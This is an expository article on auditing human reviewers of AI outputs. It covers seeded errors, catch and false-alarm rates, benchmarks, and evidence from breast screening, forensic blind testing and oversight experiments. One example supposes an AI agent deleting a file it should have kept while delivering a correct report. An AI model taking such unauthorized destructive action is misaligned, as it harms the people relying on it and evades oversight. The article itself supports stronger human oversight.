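Weaker studies show better results for training than for feedback reports. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* describes a systematic review in which extra training raised the catch rate on test sets in every study that measured it. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to say which kind of training was best. Radiologists in Vietnam found more lesions after practicing on a set of images with immediate feedback, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*.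 By contrast, *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, an observational study of 21 radiologists, linked feedback to fewer false alarms but not to a higher catch rate. Its estimate for the catch rate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

BreastScreen Australia sends each radiologist a report every three months with the number of mammograms read, the recall rate, and the cancers found and missed, according to an interview in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. Radiologists there can also look up the biopsy results of women they recalled. A company that checks AI replies usually has no comparable test to confirm whether its checkers were right.

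### Five reasons for a missed error

Before starting a feedback program, a company should find out why its reviewers miss errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarize an argument that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognize a problem, have control over their own conduct (they aren't exhausted, for example) and are motivated to do the job properly. A reviewer who can flag a reply already has the power to intervene. The other three conditions can fail in at least five ways, and feedback does not suit all of them.

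| Why the reviewer missed the error | A rough check | What feedback could change |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the standard | Point to the error and ask which rule it breaks | A good deal, if it includes the right answer and the reason |
| Cannot see the fault | Say that the reply contains an error and ask the reviewer to find it | Little, except through practice on cases |
| Defers to the AI | Present similar replies as a colleague's work | Something, if it shows where the AI goes wrong |
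| Lacks time | Give some reviewers a shorter queue for a week | Almost nothing |
| Has no reason to care | Ask what happens when an error gets through | Something, if the result matters to someone |

The last column is a judgment based on both the clinical and the AI evidence. None of the AI studies described here tested all five causes side by side.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first cause can matter. In this experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions, although the rules appeared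 at the bottom of every screen. Each participant saw just ten tables, so the rate for each type of error rests on very few examples, but the gap is large.

A reviewer with this pattern of mistakes would learn little from an overall score. A report explaining the rule they broke might help, and so might a clearer rule. If most reviewers misread the same definition, rewriting it once takes less work than sending 40 reports about it.

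Reviewers sometimes know a rule but never see evidence that someone has broken it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made a check fail visibly in others, and had a silent defect that passed the available checks in the rest. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it. An automatic test that made silent defects visible would probably help more than a monthly count of them.

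It is hard to establish that reviewers check poorly because they lack time. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. Yet among Beck and colleagues' participants, total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. The slower participants turned out to be more accurate only after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Slow work can mean care or confusion, so it is better to give some reviewers more time and see whether their accuracy improves than to compare fast reviewers with slow ones.

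### What feedback does to trust in an AI

The best direct evidence that feedback changes how people treat AI is about deference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. Participants then got advice on five of them, usually by discussing them with a chatbot, and answered again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, a "helpful" chatbot was always right and an "unhelpful" one always wrong. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant.

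In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion with a chatbot. By the fifth discussion, 95% of those with a helpful chatbot adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those with an unhelpful one. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the correct answers. The figures were 90% and 89%, so students adopted the unhelpful chatbot's answer about as often as the helpful one's, even after it had given four wrong answers in a row.

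The third experiment randomized 420 students, about half of whom had discussions with the chatbot. This time the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after a discussion.

| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
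|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The table counts students who made a mistake by following the AI. Without feedback, the good chatbot misled 38% and the bad one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students distinguished sharply between the two. Feedback seems to have protected them from the bad chatbot, which misled 21% instead of 48%, but it also seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good chatbot's single error, which misled 67% instead of 38%. The researchers found that the overall pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not test feedback's effect separately for each chatbot, but with about 50 students in each cell, a rough calculation suggests that both effects are real.

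Reviewers at the hypothetical company work with a good adviser, since 98% of the AI's replies contain no serious error. If they learned the right answer after every reply, they would mostly learn that the AI had been right again. That could lead them to check less carefully, though their job is to catch the other 2%. (Rare errors also cause trouble of their own, whatever the reviewer thinks of the AI.)

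Feedback could avoid some of this by showing where the AI fails. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 monthly replies concern refunds and 120 of those contain a serious error. Then 80 of the other 9,200 replies would contain one. The serious error rate would be 15% for refund replies and under 1% for the rest, and a reviewer who knew this could read refund replies most closely. Jones and colleagues did not test feedback by type of question, so this is an inference from their results.

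The students also argued with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, while most reviewers read a finished output. The other half of the third experiment is closer to reviewing, because students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. With feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint from a previously helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The pattern was similar, but people were much less willing to abandon an answer they were sure of.

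The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers, and all the decision-makers learned the right answers. A good record made a chatbot much more persuasive. Decision-makers adopted its last answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier discussions, and 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance. Decision-makers trusted the chatbots from the start, and feedback mainly taught them when to stop trusting them.

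All of this feedback was about the adviser and arrived within minutes. The effects that Jones and colleagues found may not apply to a monthly report on a reviewer's own catch rate, which is about the reviewer and arrives much later.

### Pay, clearer screens and second answers

If reviewers missed errors because they didn't care, paying them for accuracy should help, but three studies found no clear benefit. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no effect when they told some of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus. This was a weak test, because the bonus depended on whether an AI became more accurate by imitating the participant's questions, and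 nobody earned it. Jain and colleagues paid raters for reaching 80% accuracy, and the raters did not clearly improve.

These results make it risky to assume that reviewers who miss errors are careless, and a report written on that assumption could insult people who need better information. Motivation may still matter, though. The participants had volunteered for short, paid tasks, and many were probably trying already, while a reviewer reading their 250th reply of the month may not be.

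Extra work can also discourage people from flagging errors. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures overall, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. In signal detection terms, the extra work mostly raised their criterion for rejecting a figure. If a reviewer at the company has to write a new reply after every flag, they will have a good reason to approve replies even when a report urges them to flag more.

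A clearer interface can help people work faster without improving their judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for checking the work of an AI agent that browses the web. The interface showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the existing design, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), but when they missed an error they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, these figures are imprecise. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

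Showing people more of an AI's candidate answers and reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but only 5.3 where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People had mostly learned to copy good answers, which doesn't make them better at a reviewer's main job of rejecting bad ones.

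The same researchers found that, across their wider set of questions, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. This limit would apply to feedback as well, because a report can't make reviewers use knowledge they don't have. If reviewers can't recognize an error even after careful study, the company needs different reviewers or better tools.

Recchia and colleagues tried to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Their participants answered hard questions with help from a language model that they knew was right most of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, though the researchers found an improvement on questions the model got wrong. They had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People working with the model were right 71% of the time,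 and the model alone was right 75%. In a second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Hiding the fact that an output came from an AI might reduce reviewers' deference to one kind of error but not another. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labeled as AI-generated than if it was labeled as a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

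Neither these experiments nor the four by Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people who check AI outputs to receive or not receive regular reports on their own performance. The experiments show that feedback can change trust and that several other remedies had disappointing results, but not whether audit and feedback would raise an overseer's catch rate.

### Diagnosing 60 missed errors

Suppose the hypothetical company pays for a second check of all the replies its reviewers approved in one month, and finds the 60 serious errors they missed. A manager returns each faulty reply to the reviewer who approved it, says it contains an error and sets no time limit. The reviewers find 33 of the errors but miss the other 27 again.

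The manager then points out the 27 errors and asks which rule each one breaks. In 15 cases the reviewer did not know the rule. In the other 12 the reviewer knew it but could not have applied it, because the price the customer had paid was not on the screen.

The manager then checks the work logs for the 33 errors that reviewers could find when they looked. Reviewers approved 18 of them during hours when the queue was unusually long, which suggests a lack of time. They approved the other 15 during quiet hours, when deference or lack of interest is a more likely cause.

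| Likely cause | Missed errors | Possible remedy | Errors prevented, if the remedy works as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rule | 15 | Feedback with reasons | 5 |
| Could not see the fault | 12 | Show the price on the screen | 9 |
| Lacked time | 18 | Add staff at busy hours | 9 |
| Deferred or did not care | 15 | Feedback on where the AI fails | 5 |

These numbers are invented, including the assumption that feedback prevents a third of the errors it is suited to. On that assumption, feedback alone would cut missed errors from 60 to 50 and raise the catch rate from 70% to 75%. All the remedies together would cut missed errors to 32 and raise the catch rate to 84%.

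In practice, the causes would also be harder to separate. An error is much easier to find when someone has said that it is there, so some of the 33 probably belong with the faults that reviewers could not see. A busy reviewer may also trust the AI too much, and the company can't tell from the logs whether haste or trust led to a missed error. But even a rough count can prevent a serious mistake. If 40 of the 60 errors had involved prices that reviewers could not see, the company should put the prices on the screen before it sends anyone a report.

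## Measuring each reviewer's performance

A company can give its reviewers feedback on their individual results or on the team's. In the Cochrane review, feedback had larger effects when it contained the recipient's own data. Ivers and Foy suggest this is because people are more likely to accept individual data as a fair picture of their practice. A reviewer who reads that the team missed 60 errors can also assume that the others missed most of them. Like the link with baseline performance, this finding is tentative because it comes from an exploratory comparison between trials.

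The same analysis found no significant link between the size of the effect and the number of indicators in the audit. (An indicator is one measured aspect of performance, such as the share of patients who got a recommended test.) The number may still matter, because two opposing effects could cancel out across many trials. More indicators make a report more likely to contain something the recipient cares about, but Ivers and Foy warn that dozens or hundreds can overwhelm people. An audit of people who check AI outputs needs at least two indicators, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

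To calculate these rates, the company has to know which replies were really faulty.

### Five sources of a right answer

| Source | Main cost | Bias | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert re-review | Expert time on every reply rechecked | An expert who sees the first verdict may lean toward it | The expert misses the error too |
| Agreement with colleagues | A second reviewer for every reply | Favors the majority's habits | Rewards shared mistakes |
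| Later outcomes | Little, if the company already logs complaints | Covers only errors that somebody noticed and reported | Arrives late or never |
| Gold items (known answers) | Settling each answer once | Favors clear-cut cases | Reviewers recognize reused items |
| Seeded errors (planted faults) | Writing the faults and removing them afterward | Covers only faults that somebody thought of planting | Reviewers spot the fakes, or a fault reaches a customer |

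Expert re-review is the most direct method, but it finds missed errors slowly. If each reply takes two minutes, an expert would need 296 hours a month to recheck the hypothetical company's 8,880 approved replies. A random tenth would take about 30 hours and contain about six of the 60 missed errors, or one for every six or seven reviewers.

The expert should not know what the reviewer decided. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, hides the first examiner's decision in some checks of bullets and guns. A second examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but in a "blind verification" managers hide them. In 8 of 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss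 the evidence until they agreed. The paper gives no figure for ordinary checks, so we can't tell how many of the eight disagreements would have gone unnoticed if the second examiner had seen the notes.

Measuring agreement with colleagues is cheaper because it needs no expert, but colleagues can all miss the same mistake. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos. One video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI system that the researchers were testing flagged the mistake. A score based on agreement would have penalised a thirteenth reviewer for catching it.

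People can also agree because they all rely on the same source. When the 12 experts saw the AI's scores and reasons, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores also became more accurate, but reviewers who all deferred to a faulty AI would agree with one another too. At a prevalence of 2%, 40 reviewers who approved every reply without reading it would agree perfectly.

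Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are incomplete. Customers will probably complain about a refund that is too small but not about one that is too large. If the company judged reviewers by complaints, one who approved many overpayments would look careful. Reviewers who handle harder replies will also get more complaints. Physicians often object to their feedback by saying that their patients are different, and Ivers and Foy accept that distrust of the data is sometimes justified, because audits often can't account for differences between patients. The company can avoid much of this problem by assigning replies to reviewers at random.

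Gold items can be faulty or sound, so a set of them can measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Companies also use them to teach workers by showing them the right answer. Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To get the false-alarm rate, the company would have an expert recheck the 1,120 flagged replies, which is much less work than rechecking the approved ones.

To score someone who monitors AI agents, a company needs to know which of the agent's actions were faulty, as well as whether its final output was correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone. For example, an agent might deliver a correct report after deleting a file that it should have kept.

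### How breast screening learns the truth

Breast screening programs find out late whether a reading was correct, but reliably enough to base an audit on it. Two radiologists at BreastScreen Australia read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and a third decides if they disagree, according to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. Radiologists receive the results of all biopsies every month and an individual report every three months. New radiologists must read 2,000 cases in parallel with the official readers before their own readings count. A senior colleague goes through their missed cancers and wrong recalls with them.

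A biopsy is much better evidence than a colleague's opinion, but a woman gets one only if someone recalls her. A program learns about a missed cancer when another reader catches it or when it is diagnosed between screening rounds. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a program that reviewed both kinds of missed cancer. Its radiographers, who also read mammograms, met monthly with a supervising breast radiologist to review the cancers that only the radiologists had detected. The radiologists reviewed cancers that had appeared between rounds.

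The company could copy this by giving a sample of replies to two reviewers separately and asking an expert to settle their disagreements. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% of errors will get past both. If they misunderstand the same rules, as many as 30% could get past both, and the expert wouldn't see those errors because the reviewers wouldn't disagree about them.

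Radiologists can also take a test, such as the test sets in the Australian BREAST program. A set typically contains 60 cases, about 20 with confirmed cancer, and readers get their results as soon as they finish. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 readers' scores on their first test set with the change in their cancer detection in real screening from the two years before the test to the two years after it. Readers who caught more of the test cancers tended to improve more (correlation 0.69), but readers who correctly cleared more of the normal cases tended to improve less (−0.53). The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers tell cancers from normal cases however readily they flag cases, was almost unrelated to the change (0.07).

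The readers who improved may have differed from those whose detection fell mainly in how readily they recalled women. On the test, their median catch rate was 92.5%, with false alarms on 33.5% of normal cases, compared with 85% and 17% for the readers whose detection fell. The two groups were therefore about equally able to tell cancers from normal cases (d′ of about 1.9 and 2.0), but the readers who improved had a lower threshold for recall (a criterion of about −0.5, compared with 0). These estimates are rough because each group's two medians may come from different readers. But the readers who improved were also better at marking where the cancer was, which Qenam and colleagues take as a sign of real skill.

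Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. Among the readers whose detection rose, the rate went from about 53 to 62 cancers per 10,000 cases, while among the others it fell from 62 to 55. Regression to the mean would produce a pattern like this even if the test had no effect, and the study had no comparison group.

Test sets may be more useful for finding very weak readers than for ranking the rest. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such scores can reflect real screening performance, and reports extremely low cancer detection in 2.7% of participants. But people know when they are taking a test, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate forensic analysts' accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories had more misses and more false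 alarms on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

### Why plant errors at all

Each reviewer at the hypothetical company meets only about five faulty replies a month, which is too few to score anyone. Suppose all 40 reviewers have the same true catch rate of 70%. Each would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of catching all five and a 16% chance of catching two or fewer. In a typical month, about seven reviewers would score 100% and six or seven would score 40% or less, although all are equally good.

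A small audit in a hospital had the same difficulty. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that 50 AI-drafted discharge notes contained six omissions and one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the drafts removed the invented statement. On that error alone, those five would have a catch rate of 100% and the sixth, the least experienced, would have 0%. It is also doubtful whether the omissions were errors, because physicians left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases when they wrote the same notes by hand. A company therefore has to decide what counts as an error before it plants errors to test its reviewers.

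Dong and colleagues used planted errors to test their 12 experts. The AI had scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and given its reasons. The researchers replaced some scores with scores at least two points away. The experts, who had already scored the videos on their own, then rated how far they agreed with each AI score. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong but had not told them that some scores were fake.

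The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid, and rejected 10% of the AI scores that were about right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. Compared with the hypothetical reviewers, whose d′ is 1.8, the experts were worse at telling good from bad and more inclined to accept what the AI gave them. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

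Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts noticed 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A catch rate measured with planted errors therefore depends heavily on how large those errors are. Suppose two reviewers both catch 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. If one gets 15 four-point errors and 5 two-point errors, and the other gets the reverse, they can expect catch rates of about 49% and 36%. Each reviewer should get the same mix of error sizes so that their catch rates can be compared.

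The experts seldom changed their scores, whether the AI's output was correct (they changed 17% of ratings) or a planted error (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without revising their ratings. But an expert who had already scored the video correctly had no reason to revise, so the low revision rate is not necessarily a failing. By contrast, reviewers at the company have no earlier verdict of their own, and whatever they approve goes to the customer. The audit should therefore count what they did with the reply, and record a miss if they noted a doubt but approved the reply anyway.

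The study was small, and a single researcher who had read the AI's comments decided the right answers. This mattered little for the planted errors, because the experts distinguished them from good scores about equally well when the researchers used the experts' own earlier consensus as the standard. The researchers initially changed 34 scores but dropped eight of them because the experts' consensus was unclear or the video alone wasn't enough to verify the error. Tests that use planted errors are generally limited to clear ones, because somebody has to be able to defend the answer key.

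### Realistic, secret and harmless

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years, partly because real threats are rare. Their systems project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if they fall below a minimum score. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers from one airport to rate 600 of these images. About 34% looked artificially placed or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. The officers knew that every image contained a fake and had just had an hour's introduction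 to the flaws to look for, so they may notice fewer flaws while working.

Unconvincing fakes inflate a reviewer's score. If a third of the company's seeded errors were obviously fake, a reviewer who catches 55% of real errors would score 70%. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that officers might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a threat.

The best seeded errors are based on real ones, so the company could take faulty replies from earlier months and change the names, dates and amounts. It should include errors that reviewers missed, since a set based only on errors they caught would be too easy. It should also include omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, observes that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. To check the difficulty, the company can compare the share of seeded errors the team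 catches with the share of real errors it caught, which the full recheck put at 70%. If the team catches 90% of the seeded errors, the seeded errors are too easy.

The Houston laboratory's experience suggests that test cases are hard to keep secret. Its quality staff submitted 973 disguised cases between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognized 51 of the 901 they completed. The clues included forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold one. Two analysts who worked near each other also noticed that they had almost identical drug samples. In AI work, similar clues might be an unusual account number, a style unlike the AI's own, or the same seeded reply in two colleagues' queues on the same day.

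The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for recognizing a test case and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. It used their explanations to make test cases harder to recognize, but Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the program. Reviewers who read hundreds of replies could easily be distracted by hunting for fakes, so the company would do better to ask them to report suspected fakes without paying them for it. It should leave any fake that a reviewer recognizes out of that reviewer's score. Reviewers should know that the program exists, because discovering a secret program would damage their trust in the data, but they should not know which replies are fake.

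Someone other than the reviewers being tested should plant the errors. In Houston, a separate quality division prepares most of the cases and reports directly to senior management. Five people share the work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a program needs at least two full-time staff. Fake text is easier to produce than fake blood samples, but someone still has to write the errors, check the answer key and track the results.

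Answer keys can be wrong. One Houston analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right because the quality staff had contaminated the sample. When several good reviewers miss the same seeded error, the company should examine the error before it blames them.

A seeded error must never reach a customer, even if the reviewer approves it. The simplest safeguard is to plant the error in a copy of a reply that the company has already handled, and to block the copy from being sent. If the reviewer monitors agents, the faulty action should take place in a simulation. The company also has to keep seeded errors out of any data it uses to train the AI. Houston took similar precautions when it restricted its test fingerprints to the local police database to keep them out of the state and national ones.

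### How uncertain one person's score is

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a reviewer who scores 70% on 20 items, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 85%, so the reviewer's true rate could be well below or well above the team's average.

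It takes far more seeded errors to tell two reviewers apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true catch rates of 70% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, each person needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Houston aimed to make test cases 5% of its casework. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 250 replies a month would see 12 or 13 seeded errors a month and would need almost two years to reach 290. Comparing one reviewer with a fixed standard of 80% requires fewer seeded errors, about 137, because only the reviewer's score is uncertain.

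Radiologists can also have too few cases for an audit to measure their performance reliably. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) calculated how many mammograms a radiologist must read before an audit can confirm with 95% confidence that their performance is adequate. A radiologist who finds cancer at the typical US rate of 4.4 per 1,000 needs 2,770 mammograms to show that they are above the minimum of 2.4, but the average US radiologist read 1,777 a year. Showing that a typical recall rate is not too high takes only 120 mammograms, because recalls are much more common than cancers.

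False alarms are easier to measure at the company too. A reviewer who wrongly flags 25 of 245 sound replies in a month has a false-alarm rate of 10%, with an interval of 7% to 15%. One month's data is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who flags far too many replies, but not one who misses somewhat too many errors.

Burnside and colleagues examined three years of records for four radiologists. Two fell below the minimum cancer detection rate in one of the years, and they might have been sent for retraining if only that year had been audited. Over all three years, all four were clearly adequate.

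Ranking reviewers would make such mistakes routine. If all 40 reviewers had a true catch rate of 70% and each got 20 seeded errors, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The highest score would typically be around 90% and the lowest around 50%. The next month, different people would probably be at the top and bottom, and a manager who had spoken to the lowest scorers would see most of them improve by chance.

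When reviewers do differ, the best estimate of a reviewer's true catch rate is between their own score and the team's average. If true catch rates also vary by about 10 points, roughly half of the variation in scores is real. In that case, a reviewer who scores 50% in a team that averages 70% probably has a true rate near 60%. That reviewer may well need help, but less than someone whose true rate is 50%.

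Pooling several months makes the estimate more precise. The table assumes 20 seeded errors per reviewer each month and a score of 70%.

| Data | Seeded errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one month | 20 | 48% to 85% |
| One reviewer, three months | 60 | 57% to 80% |
| One reviewer, a year | 240 | 64% to 75% |
| Whole team, one month | 800 | 67% to 73% |

The team's score is precise after one month, but the clinical trials favor individual data. A physician can make hundreds of relevant prescribing decisions in a year, whereas reviewers see too few errors in a month for their individual catch rates to be very informative. Each month, the company could still give each reviewer their false-alarm rate and the seeded errors they missed. It could report their catch rate, with its interval, every three months.

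Pooling for longer than that brings in older data, which Burnside and colleagues note are a poorer guide to current skill. A reviewer who rose from 60% to 80% halfway through the year would have an annual score of 70%, which would hide the improvement. Burnside and colleagues suggest using routine results to pick out people who may be performing poorly, then testing them on a set with many more cancers than usual. The company could likewise give extra seeded errors to the few reviewers whose three-month scores look low, and wait for the results before deciding whether anyone has a problem.

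## Choosing the comparison and the target

A reviewer who learns that their catch rate is 70% can't tell whether that is good without something to compare it with. *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback* (Gude, Brown and colleagues, 2019) examined the comparators used in 146 randomized trials. In 88 trials, the feedback compared recipients with other professionals (a benchmark). In 17 it compared them with their own earlier performance (a trend), and in 16 with a level that somebody expected them to reach (an explicit target). Some trials combined these, and 48 had no comparator or did not report one. Researchers explained their choice of comparator in only eight trials.

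The same score can look good or bad depending on the comparison. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate has risen from 60% last quarter to 68%, while the team averages 70% and the best reviewers reach 80%. The new rate looks like a success compared with last quarter, roughly normal compared with the team average, and 12 points short compared with the best reviewers. A reviewer who sees all three comparisons can pick the most flattering one. But extra comparisons also help people judge whether a gap is real, so Gude and colleagues suggest showing few at first and giving more on request. They recommend including a trend, but never on its own, because past performance doesn't show a person what level to aim for.

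### Average peers or the best peers

In the current Cochrane review, trials that compared professionals with top peers or a benchmark had larger effects, while comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive because the analysis compared different trials with one another. Gude and colleagues found two head-to-head trials, which randomly assigned people to feedback with or without a peer comparison. Both found small gains from including it. Gude and colleagues also cite a re-analysis of an earlier set of 118 trials that found no benefit from adding benchmarks.

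An average may be a weak comparator because it leaves many people with no gap to close. Gude and colleagues write that at most half of recipients will see a gap between their own performance and the mean. Strictly, that is true of the median, and the share of people below the mean can be more than half or much less. If 30 of the hypothetical company's 40 reviewers catch 80% of errors and the other 10 catch 40%, the mean is 70%, and three-quarters of the team will learn that they are above average. In the interview studies that Gude and colleagues reviewed, some clinicians who found themselves "in the middle" felt no need to improve.

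When nearly everyone performs badly, comparing people with their peers can make bad practice look normal. In one trial to increase use of a preferred drug, the researchers left out benchmarks because few physicians were prescribing it. If the average reviewer opens the customer's order for only 30% of refund replies, the company should compare reviewers with a fixed standard and leave the average out of the report.

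Very high benchmarks can also fail. Some low performers in the interview studies thought them unachievable and questioned or ignored the feedback. Gude and colleagues therefore suggest comparing low performers with the average and everyone else with the top 10%. Clinicians also rejected comparisons with groups they considered different from their own. Likewise, a reviewer who handles disputed refunds will reasonably object to a benchmark from colleagues who handle password resets.

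### Calculating an achievable benchmark

An achievable benchmark is the mean performance of the best 10% of a group. It is demanding, but colleagues doing the same job have reached it, so it is hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

At the company, the best 10% of reviewers are four people. Suppose each reviewer gets 60 seeded errors over three months, and these four catch 54, 52, 52 and 51. Together they catch 209 of 240, or 87%.

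That figure is probably too high, because people with the best scores tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. If all 40 reviewers had a true catch rate of 70%, the top four would still average about 80%, and the company would be showing the other 36 a gap in skill that did not exist. To avoid this, the company can choose the top four from one quarter's results and calculate the benchmark from their results in the next quarter. If they then catch 50, 49, 47 and 46 errors, the benchmark is 192 out of 240, or 80%.

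Before ranking anyone by catch rate, the company should also exclude reviewers who flag too many sound replies. Otherwise, someone who flagged every reply would catch every error and come first.

Kiefe and colleagues (2001), in *Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback*, tested achievable benchmarks with 70 physicians in Alabama and 2,978 of their patients with diabetes. All the physicians took part in the same improvement program, which reviewed their charts and gave them feedback on their own performance. A randomly chosen half also received the benchmarks in their feedback. According to Gude and colleagues, the other half saw the mean instead.

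The share of patients who got a flu vaccine rose from 40% to 58% among those whose physicians had achievable benchmarks, and from 40% to 46% in the comparison group. Afterward, patients in the benchmark group had higher odds of appropriate care for vaccination (odds ratio 1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.96), foot examinations (1.33, 1.05 to 1.69) and long-term glucose control testing (1.33, 1.04 to 1.69). The results for two other blood tests became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for physician characteristics.

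This is good evidence that the comparator can matter. But physicians can give vaccines more often simply by deciding to, which isn't true of spotting errors.

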